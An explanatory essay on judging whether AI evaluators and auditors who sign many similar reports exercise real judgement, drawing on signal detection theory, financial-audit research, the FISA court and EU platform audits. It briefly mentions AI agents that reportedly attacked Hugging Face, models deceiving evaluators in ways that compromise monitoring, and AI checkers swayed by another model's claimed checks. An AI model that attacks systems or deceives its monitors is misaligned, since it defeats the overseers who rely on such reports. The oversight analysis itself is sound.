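# How to tell independent judgement from routine approval when an AI evaluator signs many similar reports

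## Who signs reports on AI systems, and what does the signature claim?

Outside evaluators and auditors test a company's AI models, or inspect its safety and security practices, and sign a report stating their conclusion. Customers, insurers and legislators rely on these reports because developers keep most of the evidence confidential, including training records, unreleased models and security arrangements. The signer is the person or organisation that signs the report and answers for its conclusion, and the assessed company is the one whose system or practices it covers.

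A few organisations sign many reports on AI systems, often on successive models from the same few developers. The reports tend to look alike, so a reader may fairly wonder whether anyone still weighs the evidence. Independent judgement means that the signer based the conclusion on the evidence and would have reached a different one had the evidence differed. Routine approval means signing a favourable report regardless of the evidence. If the system is sound, both can produce the same report. Financial auditors, environmental auditors, credit-rating agencies and doctors who read screening scans have faced this problem for much longer than AI evaluators have, and most measurements of it come from their fields.

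### The signers

The best-known signers are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio tests their abilities in biology. Transluce is a research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry body. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Consultancies came later. In mid-September 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this as the first arrangement of its kind.

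Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit both with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed. (The paper is a detailed proposal for how AI audits should work. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the likely auditors helped to write the specification.)

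Firms that issue security or bias audits do a narrower job, checking a company's controls or a hiring tool's results against a list of requirements that somebody else wrote. For instance, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who screen candidates with an automated tool to obtain a bias audit of the tool no more than a year before they use it.

### Evaluation, audit, certification

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification", "audit" and "certificate" loosely, but the differences matter for what a signer has promised. In the vocabulary of Brundage and colleagues, an evaluation measures or characterises a system, for example by finding how often a model completes a simulated hacking task. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's records, technologies and claims, to give assurance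 that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. A certificate reduces the result to a statement that a company or product meets a particular standard until a particular date.

An auditor needs criteria to judge a system against, whereas an evaluator can publish a number and leave the reader to decide whether it is alarming. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, makes this point. It also records one commenter's view that if auditors can be held liable for false assurance, as in finance, the questions they answer should be as close to yes-or-no as possible. Without agreed standards, an audit involves weighing many factors, and the agency argued that readers then need to know the scope and method before they can compare one report with another.

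Companies also want different things from an outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists three purposes. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own tests, either by re-running them or by reviewing the method and reasoning. In robustness assessment, the outsider challenges the same safety claim with methods it chooses itself. In supplementation, the outsider adds expertise or staff to the developer's internal work. A signature on supplementation work is only weak evidence of independent judgement, because the signer's role was closer to a contractor's than a judge's.

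Brundage and colleagues recommend that a full report cover the scope of the work, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. The public may get a redacted version while the board or a regulator gets the full one. In practice, some evaluators publish complete reports on their own websites, but often there are only a few lines in the developer's "system card", the document that accompanies a new model. NPR found that there can be little detail about how evaluators reached their results. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

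The auditor and the company work together, and the company may fix a defect before the report is published. Brundage and colleagues give this as their reason for mostly using favourable conclusions as examples. A favourable published report can therefore follow an audit that privately found defects.

### How much assurance a report offers

Two reports can reach the same conclusion on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible.

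| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can still miss | Feasible when (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its programming interface, plus some internal information | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of the system's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
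| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors loosely estimate that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time of writing, but concede that some other fields would not call such work an audit. Anthropic has promised Accenture access that would go beyond AAL-1.

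The assurance level limits what a reader can blame a signer for. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. If the company hid a dangerous model and the signer reported no problem, the signer may have weighed all the available evidence honestly. A reader could still fairly object if the report claimed more than AAL-1 allows. It is harder to excuse a signer who missed a defect that an audit at the stated level should have caught.

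### Independence of status and independent judgement

"Independent" can describe an evaluator's status or their judgement. Independence of status means having no ties, such as shared ownership, fees, side business or favours, and an outsider with the right documents can check it. Independent judgement means that the evaluator reasons from the evidence to the conclusion themselves, which a register of interests can't show.

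The financial auditing profession asks auditors for "independence in fact and appearance". Independence in fact is a state of mind in which outside pressure does not affect the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider would see no circumstances suggesting that it does. The profession asks for both because outsiders can directly observe only the second.

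METR's ties to AI companies make it look less independent and give it a motive to soften findings, but they don't show whether it ever has. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep relations cordial. It also reports that it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, on a model from the same family as the attackers, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) recounts that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay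 on good terms with the laboratories.

The opposite case, an inspector who has no conflicts of interest but exercises no judgement, gets less attention. She might earn a fixed public salary, own no shares and have no friends in the industry, yet copy last year's conclusion into this year's form.

Legal rules mostly concern a verifier's status, because officials can check it. California's new criteria for AI verifiers, in the enacted text at CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), let a verifier accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses but forbid any payment that depends on the result. The verifier must have no operational or management dependence on that company and must stay free of its control "in reaching conclusions". That last requirement comes nearest to judgement, yet a verifier can meet it and still sign a report without examining it. Business ties can also involve different parts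 of the same company. Accenture already has another business relationship, with a different part of Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies, and NPR noted that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict.

### Why one signer produces so many similar reports

Signers are in short supply. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of the most capable models. The work also calls for an unusual range of skills. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, that list expertise from cybersecurity to mental health.

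Developers release new models often and alter existing ones between releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They call for a new review after each major release or serious incident, as well as periodic deep assessments. A signer who follows that advice will repeatedly write about systems that differ only a little from the last one.

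Standards also make reports more alike. Brundage and colleagues ask for a standard report structure and for automated, reproducible procedures wherever feasible. SB 813 directs the responsible state agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards for consistency and comparability, and to let one report meet several similar legal requirements where practicable. Yearly requirements such as New York City's also put reports on a regular schedule. People who want better audits are therefore asking for some of the resemblance that makes readers suspicious. Reports from different signers are not yet very similar, and the Forum complains that assessors design their studies so differently that results are hard to compare. For now, the likeness is probably strongest among reports from the same signer, who has good practical reasons to reuse an earlier test suite.

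### Who has to commission a report

At the start of December 2026, almost nobody was yet signing reports on AI systems from the developers of the most capable models. NPR reported in the autumn that no law required third-party evaluations of the kind it described. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits, but only from 2028.

California has legislated on who may verify or audit AI without requiring developers to hire a verifier or auditor. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists its companion bill as law from the same day. Under SB 813 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 expressly leaves developers free to hire no one, but it gives them a mild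 incentive to do so, since a court hearing a claim for harm can treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. Designated verifiers must report each year on their methods, changes in governance or funding that bear on their independence, and changes to their application details. The list does not include how often they found something wrong, the figure a reader worried about routine approval would want first.

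California is considering stronger rules. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's office presented *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report from four outside experts he had asked to advise on the state's AI safety laws. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters adds that California would license the auditors, could revoke a licence for lack of independence or competence, and should consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Verifiers would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These proposals are not binding unless the legislature acts, and legislators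 could introduce new bills only from 7 December.

Elsewhere, companies choose whether to use outside evaluators. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use them but does not require it. Developers also sign the accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose AI voluntarily. In a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The US government tests models under a June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing, though a bill of 10 November would require the National Security Agency to review covered models before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains.

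The main federal audit bill is unsettled. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require independent audits and vary developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The first version would have barred states from adding their own audit duties. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported no full text ten days later. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico, as cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu is also drafting a testing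 and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

People disagree about whether requiring assessments by law would reduce rubber-stamping. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, fears that companies will commission tests for show, to reassure the public, and told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that organisations that undergo an assessment only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum. Both can be right, because a mandate stops companies from going without a report but also creates a market for the cheapest report that will pass.

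## What separates independent judgement from routine approval?

An evaluator's judgement is independent if its conclusion would have been different had the facts been different. This is hard to test because the reader has to compare the published report with a hypothetical one that the same signer would have written about a system with a serious defect, in the same hours and from the same kind of documents.

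*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical financial auditors who both issue clean opinions. Auditor A does almost no work and issues a boilerplate opinion, while auditor B audits thoroughly. Serious misstatements are fairly rare in public companies' accounts, so A's opinion is accurate too, but A would certainly have missed a misstatement if there had been one. The paper quotes the position of the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, whose members check whether an auditor did the work needed to detect a misstatement "in the event one exists", rather than whether the accounts turned out to be wrong.

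Doxey and colleagues, by contrast, define audit quality as accuracy, and argue that the worry about auditor A is really about her accuracy over many audits. They are right in principle, since A will eventually miss a misstatement. But if misstatements are rare, it may take a very long record of audits to show this.

The test is also a matter of degree. A signer may catch a glaring defect but approve a report with a subtle one, so the reader has to specify how large a difference in the facts should have changed the conclusion. When an evaluation gives only a number and no verdict, the test is whether the number would have changed.

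### Hits and false alarms

For a report that does reach a verdict, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Adverse report | Favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| **Defective system** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound system** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The hit rate is the share of defective systems on which the signer reports the defect. The false alarm rate is the share of sound systems on which the signer reports a defect. The rest of the table can be calculated from these two rates, because each row adds up to 100%.

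Both rows are necessary. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a memory test in which someone sees 25 faces and later says "yes, I saw that one" to all 25. The person may have an excellent memory, or may remember none of them and say yes to everything. The test can distinguish these cases only if it also includes new faces. Similarly, a signer who has approved 25 sound systems may be a good judge or may approve everything.

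A hit also takes two steps, discovering a defect and reporting it. DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality, which Doxey and colleagues cite, is the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach and report it. A signer with a hit rate of 50% might discover half of all defects and report every one, or discover 90% and leave nearly half of those unreported. The hit rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a signer needs better methods or more willingness to report what it finds.

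### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, explains these rates by two factors, how well the signer can tell defective systems from sound ones and how much evidence the signer requires before reporting a problem. For each system, the evidence of a defect may be weak or strong. Defective systems look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because a sound system can produce an odd test result and a defective one can behave well during testing. The signer sets a threshold and reports adversely on every system whose evidence exceeds it.

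Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

and the threshold, c, is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. So d' measures how different defective and sound systems look to this signer. If d' is 0, the signer can't tell them apart. The threshold c is 0 when the signer's cut-off is halfway between the two groups. A positive c means the signer leans towards favourable reports, and a negative c means it leans towards adverse ones.

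The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, so remedies for failing eyesight or attention would not work.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a close version of the sensitivity test on five AI models that were checking another model's work. Each of 19 tasks contained a restaurant request, customer reviews and a recommendation. The researchers kept the request and reviews fixed and made the recommendation either correct or wrong on one point. The checkers rejected over 99% of the wrong recommendations and named the real fault in 98% of those cases.

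They also rejected many correct ones. The researchers then attached increasingly long accounts of the checks that the other model claimed to have made. When the reviews didn't carry the restaurants' names, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the fullest, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The drop in accuracy could be mistaken for a loss of ability, but the checkers had become better at telling mistakes from correct work (d' rose from 2.4 to 2.7) and more inclined to reject both (c fell from −0.94 to −1.58). The experiment is a limited guide to AI evaluation because the review that exposed the mistake was always on the screen, whereas an evaluator of a new model has to find the evidence.

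### Strict, lenient, hasty and routine signers

Suppose that 10% of AI systems have a serious defect, and that several signers each report on 1,000 systems, 100 of them defective. (The rates below are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any signer who has them.)

A strict signer reports 80 of the 100 defects and raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 systems without defects. That leaves 875 favourable reports, 20 of them on defective systems, so a favourable report from her lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to 2.3%. Her d' is z(80%) − z(5%) = 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5.

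A lenient signer reports only 50 of the defects but rarely raises a false alarm. A routine approver issues an adverse report on 1% of systems, whether they are defective or sound, perhaps because of a missing form.

| Signer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Chance of a defect after a favourable report | Chance of a defect after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.3% | 64% |
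| Lenient | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 5.3% | 92% |
| Honest but hasty | 50% | 15% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.1% | 27% |
| Strict, but yields in close cases | 46% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 5.6% | 91% |
| Strict, but signs half the reports unread | 40% | 2.5% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 6.4% | 64% |
| Routine approver | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2.3 | 10% | 10% |

Leniency is therefore different from routine approval. The lenient signer tells defective systems from sound ones as well as the strict signer does, but she wants stronger evidence before she objects, so her adverse reports are rare and deserve more trust than anyone else's in the table. If a regulator persuaded her to lower her threshold, she would report more real defects, whereas the routine approver, given the same instruction, would only issue more adverse reports at random.

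The honest but hasty signer weighs the evidence each time but gathers too little of it. She reports as many defects as the lenient signer and raises thirty times as many false alarms. Her conclusions depend only weakly on the facts, though more time might fix that. If she worked ever faster, her d' would fall towards 0, and her reports would become as uninformative as the routine approver's, however sincere she was. A d' of 0 therefore shows that the reports are worthless, but not whether the cause is haste or routine approval.

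Another signer follows the client's wishes only in close cases. In the table, she has the strict signer's ability and threshold, but gives way whenever the evidence is above her own threshold and below the lenient signer's. Her results are almost the same as the lenient signer's. Client pressure is therefore hard to detect from the rates alone, because an honest belief in a high threshold and a habit of obliging the client produce nearly the same numbers. The two could be distinguished if she obliged only some clients, since her threshold would then vary by client.

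The signer who leaves half her reports unread may be the most realistic worry in an organisation with a long queue of similar systems. She objects only after reading the file, so her adverse reports are as reliable as the strict signer's. Her favourable reports are much less valuable, and a reader may be unable to tell from an individual report whether she read the file.

Counting correct reports would rank these people badly. The routine approver is right 89% of the time, because most systems are sound, while the hasty signer is right 81.5%. If only 2% of systems were defective, the routine approver would score 97%, beating the strict signer's 95%. Ramsay and Tubbs (2005), in *Analysis of Diagnostic Tasks in Accounting Research Using Signal Detection Theory*, call percentage correct an invalid and unreliable measure of accountants' and auditors' judgements for a similar reason, which is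 that it ignores any lean towards one answer. When they used d' and c to reanalyse data related to two published accounting studies, they had to revise the conclusions.

The gap between the d' values of 2.5 and 2.6 in the table means nothing. The formula for d' also assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. When it doesn't, d' can change even though only the threshold has moved. For example, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports experiments in which d' wrongly indicated lower ability when people became more willing to call a bag suspicious.

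Short records are worse. A signer who has never issued an adverse report has a rate of zero in both rows, and z has no finite value at zero. Stanislaw and Todorov say that most researchers then set d' to 0. They also describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. This correction gives a d' of about 0.95 to someone who has approved 27 sound systems and 3 defective ones, even though she has never told one kind from the other.

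### Where the threshold ought to be

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, the lenient signer misses 30 more defects than the strict one and raises about 40 fewer false alarms. Her approach does less harm overall only if a missed defect is less than about 1.35 times as harmful as a false alarm. For a serious safety defect in a widely used model, it is hard to believe the ratio is that low. A lenient signer may therefore exercise real judgement and can still be the wrong person for the job.

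*A signal detection theory approach to analyzing the efficiency* (Karim and Siegel, 1998) applies the theory to auditors looking for management fraud. The analysis suggests that auditors must accept disproportionately many false alarms to remain effective, and even more as the cost of missed fraud rises relative to that of a false alarm. By that reasoning, a signer who never raises a false alarm is probably missing real problems.

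Asking signers what threshold they use may not reveal the one they apply. *Threshold adjustment in response to asymmetric loss functions* (2002) reports two studies of auditors deciding whether there was "substantial doubt" that a company would survive. The researchers inferred the auditors' thresholds from their probability estimates and disclosure choices. The auditors needed a lower probability to disclose the doubt for the more troubled company, which the researchers attributed to the unequal consequences of the two possible mistakes. This shift didn't appear when the researchers asked some of the auditors to state their thresholds.

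### How far a favourable report should change a reader's mind

A reader who has a rough idea of the signer's two rates can update on a favourable report with one multiplication:

odds of a defect afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

With a 10% base rate, the odds of a defect before the report are 1 to 9. A favourable report multiplies them by 0.21 if it comes from the strict signer, 0.50 from the lenient signer and 1 from the routine approver. False alarm rates are usually low, so the share of defect-free cases that get a favourable report is close to 1 and hardly affects the result. To interpret a favourable report, the reader mostly needs to know what share of defects the signer misses. So d' alone doesn't determine how reassuring a report is. The strict and lenient signers have nearly the same d', but the lenient signer's favourable reports leave more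 than twice the risk.

How common defects are before review matters just as much. If 30% of systems were defective, a favourable report from the strict signer would still leave an 8.3% chance of a defect. That is close to the 10% chance left by the routine approver's worthless report in the original example, where fewer systems were defective.

### Why outsiders can rarely fill in the table

Only someone who knows which systems were defective can do these calculations, and outsiders rarely know. Doxey and colleagues call this the measurability paradox: checking whether an audit opinion was accurate requires knowing the true state of the accounts, and anyone who already knew that wouldn't need the audit.

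Estimates of undiscovered defects vary widely even in financial audit, which has decades of records. Doxey and colleagues cite work by Dyck, Morse and Zingales suggesting that 41% of US companies were materially misstating their accounts before the reforms of 2002. They also cite a recent anonymous survey in which no executives admitted to fraud in their company's financial statements when asked directly, while indirect questioning produced an estimate of 12.4% over five years, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 24%.

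Doxey and colleagues doubt that undetected misstatements are common. They point out that the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found 4,412 audits deficient between 2004 and 2021, yet uncovered only 233 cases in which the company had to restate its accounts. That is fair evidence against the highest estimates. It also means that most of the deficient audits were of accounts that nobody had to correct. Auditor A is in this position, so her record would look fine despite her poor work.

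Sometimes the outcome an evaluator was judging later becomes known. *To be or not to be* examined 2,547 Swedish companies that went bankrupt in 2010 and had filed accounts the year before. Their auditors had seldom warned that the company might not survive, but this finding covers only companies that failed. Without knowing how often the same auditors issued warnings about companies that survived, nobody can calculate d' or tell whether the auditors were poor at recognising companies at risk or just needed strong evidence before issuing a warning. Some of the companies may also have looked healthy when the auditor signed.

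Readers have even less evidence for judging AI evaluators. No event like bankruptcy settles whether a model was dangerous when the evaluator signed, and people disagree about what counts as a serious defect. Developers may replace a model before its flaws show. When they fix a defect before publication, a hit looks like a correct approval from outside. Most signs are therefore indirect, such as a long run of favourable reports, and can raise or lower suspicion but can't establish either rate. To measure the rates, somebody has to know the true answer in each test case, either by planting a defect before the signer sees it or by doing an independent back-check afterwards.

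## What does a long run of favourable reports show?

Suppose an evaluator has signed 40 reports on AI systems, all favourable. A reader's suspicion should depend largely on the base rate, which is the share of those systems that had a serious defect.

The strict signer of the previous section reports 80% of defects and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. If 10% of the systems she sees are defective, the chance that any one of her reports is favourable is

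(10% × 20%) + (90% × 95%) = 87.5%

If the reports are independent of one another, the chance of 40 in a row is 0.875 to the power of 40, or 0.48%. A routine approver who never objects produces the same run every time. A reader who began by thinking that 5% of signers approve by routine should now put the probability for this signer at

5% ÷ (5% + 95% × 0.48%) = 92%

Now suppose that only 1% of systems are defective and the signer raises false alarms on only 0.5% of sound ones. She would produce the run 59% of the time, and the probability of routine approval rises from 5% to 8%. The middle rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

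| Defective systems | False alarm rate | Chance that a diligent signer approves 40 in a row | Probability of routine approval after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 9.4% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 59% | 8% |

Outsiders don't know which row applies. A reader who thinks the first and last rows are equally likely should arrive at 15%. This is much closer to 8% than to 92% because 40 clean reports are also evidence that defects are rare.

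The 92% is too high because these calculations include only two kinds of signer. A lenient signer, who reports half of all defects and almost never raises a false alarm, would produce the run 11% of the time at a base rate of 10%, over 20 times as often as the strict signer. If the reader starts with a 5% probability of routine approval and splits the rest evenly between strict and lenient, the probabilities after the run are about 49% for routine approval, 49% for leniency and 2% for strictness. So the reader can be fairly sure that the signer isn't strict, but can't be sure whether she weighs the evidence at all.

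### Why 40 related models are not 40 trials

Multiplying 87.5% by itself 40 times assumes that the reports' results are statistically independent. But successive AI models from one developer usually share training data, methods and safety staff, so if the first is sound, the next probably is too. And if the signer reuses tests that missed a defect in one model, they will probably miss it in the rest.

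In the extreme case, the 40 reports cover four families of ten models, and the signer's conclusion about the first model in a family holds for the other nine. The run then amounts to four trials. A strict signer facing a 10% base rate would approve all four families 59% of the time (0.875 to the power of 4), and the probability of routine approval falls from 92% to 8%. Real families are less uniform, so the true probability lies between 8% and 92%. A reader can roughly judge where by counting the developers and separately trained models behind the reports.

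The same dependence makes the run less reassuring about the systems, because 40 favourable reports from one test suite may all repeat a single oversight.

### Better measures than the approval rate

Systems differ, so a signer who examines each one should find different faults. A reader can compare the number, subject and severity of findings across reports. Severity matters because a routine approver can easily learn to include a few harmless criticisms. Ten reports that each ask for better documentation may have taken no more thought than ten that find no faults. A finding is better evidence of independent judgement if it made the company retrain a model, delay a release or withdraw a claim.

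If a test has a pass mark, readers can check whether results cluster just on the passing side. For example, New York City's bias audits of hiring tools report each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The city's law sets no pass mark, but under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Suppose a signer's audits contain 16 ratios close to 0.8, and 14 of them are just above it. If the ratios were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that favourable would happen about 0.2% of the time.

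Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat produced a suspicious cluster of results just under the legal limit. Bunching can also be innocent, because a company may adjust its tool until it passes. In that case, the early measurements should be below the mark, and the tool should have changed before the later ones. A complete log of test runs would reveal whether somebody instead kept the same tool and repeated the test, or altered the sample, until the ratio passed.

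Comparing signers that assess similar systems avoids the need to know the base rate. If one objects four times as often as another, at least one of them has the wrong threshold or is missing something. But companies usually choose their signers, so a signer that looks strict may just have worse clients.

### A court that approved almost everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides, mostly in secret, on government requests to conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence. In 2013 it looked like a rubber stamp, because official statistics showed that it approved over 99% of applications. Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, explained the figure in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

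The statistics count only final applications. The government normally sends the court a near-final draft at least seven days before the final application. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge reads both documents and lets the government know whether to expect approval, conditions, a request for more information or a hearing. The government can then amend the application, ask for a hearing, submit it unchanged or drop it. Since the government usually learns in advance that a refusal is likely, it has little reason to submit the application and be formally refused.

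The court had only just begun to count how often this process changed anything. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of the matters submitted involved substantive changes that resulted from the court's inquiry or action. This figure excludes typographical corrections but includes changes to both the information the government provided and the powers the court granted, so an added fact and a shortened surveillance order can each count as a substantive change. Walton considered the three months typical, but conceded that it can be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it.

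The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the data were "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was pushing back on. He has a point, because the letters don't show how large the changes were or how many unjustified requests got through. Judges who routinely asked for one more paragraph could produce a figure like 24.4%. Still, the count refutes the simplest accusation, that the judges signed whatever the government sent them. The 99% approval rate could not have confirmed or refuted it.

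Walton also drew a comparison with criminal wiretaps, which he said go through a similar process of draft and final applications. From 2008 to 2012, courts declined to authorise five of 13,593 requests. A near-perfect approval rate is apparently normal when applicants can test a draft on the court first. But the comparison can't show that either kind of court is strict enough, because both may be lenient.

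### Selection before submission, correction before signature

The court's figures illustrate two innocent ways a careful signer can end up with only favourable reports. Weak cases may be screened out before they reach her, or she may find a defect and sign only after the company has repaired it.

When a developer screens out defective models before submitting the rest, the signer sees fewer defects. Suppose that 10% of a developer's models have a serious defect, that its own tests catch 90% of those, and that it abandons every model that fails. Only 1.1% of the models that reach the signer are defective, so a long run of approvals is unremarkable. But the remaining defects are the ones the developer's tests missed, and a signer with similar tests is likely to miss them too. She may therefore catch a much smaller share of them than her usual hit rate suggests.

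To confirm selection, a reader would need a list of every assessment that the signer began or the company proposed, including those the company withdrew or postponed, with dates and reasons. The company's own test results for those models would show whether it had good grounds for withdrawing or postponing them. The reader would also need to know what happened to the models afterwards, because a company that withdraws a model from assessment and then releases it without a report, or with a report from somebody else, has avoided an adverse finding rather than filtered out a bad system.

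Corrections should be visible in the files. At the 10% base rate, the strict signer should object to about five of 40 draft reports. If she can produce five or so files in which a dated draft records a defect, the company describes a repair and a new test confirms that the repair worked, the 40 favourable reports are what a careful signer would have published. If nothing changed in any of the 40 files, the original calculation applies to the drafts, and the run deserves as much suspicion as it did before anyone mentioned corrections.

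The earliest draft is the most useful record, because later ones may already reflect the company's comments. If a finding in the draft is missing from the final report, the company may have repaired the system or persuaded the signer to delete the finding, and only the repair counts in her favour. The surveillance court keeps its lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes on each application, so that whoever considers a renewal can see the earlier problems. An evaluator who writes about successive models could keep a similar file, and could publish the number of substantive corrections each year without disclosing anything confidential.

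### Audits of large online platforms

Public reports on AI systems are still too few for most of these comparisons. Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) provide many more. Article 37 requires every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor judges each legal obligation separately, from handling complaints to protecting minors, and a few firms judge the same obligations at many companies. ChatGPT will soon come under these rules. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties apply from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

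In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) counted the verdicts in the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. Adding up her counts by auditor gives the following distribution. The percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

| Auditor | Services | Verdicts | In compliance | Partly compliant | Not compliant | Range of compliance across services | No conclusion |
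|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 620 | 94% | 5% | 0.6% | 90–97% | 28 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 213 | 79% | 10% | 10% | 66–93% | 55 |
| KPMG | 3 | 204 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 68–85% | 25 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 (X) | 81 | 89% | 0% | 11% | – | 2 |
| Holistic AI | 1 (Wikipedia) | 77 | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | 0 |

(Zornetta credits EY with nine audits but names ten clients.) The legend in the YouTube audit report that Google (2024) published classes "partly compliant" as a negative opinion with a limited exception. If partial compliance is counted that way, EY gave negative opinions on 6% of the obligations it judged, and Deloitte and KPMG on about 21%.

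EY's reports are more favourable and more alike than the other firms' reports. Routine approval may be part of the reason, but differences between the firms' clients could account for much of this large gap. The ten services EY examined belong to only five companies, and Google's parent owns five of the ten. EY gave Facebook and Instagram identical verdicts on all the transparency obligations, which Zornetta lists separately. Both services belong to Meta, so they probably share the staff and systems that EY examined. EY's verdicts did vary between companies. It found Google Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube only partly compliant with the same reporting duty on which it passed Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat. Among Deloitte's clients, Booking.com alone accounts for 17 of the firm's 22 "not compliant" verdicts.

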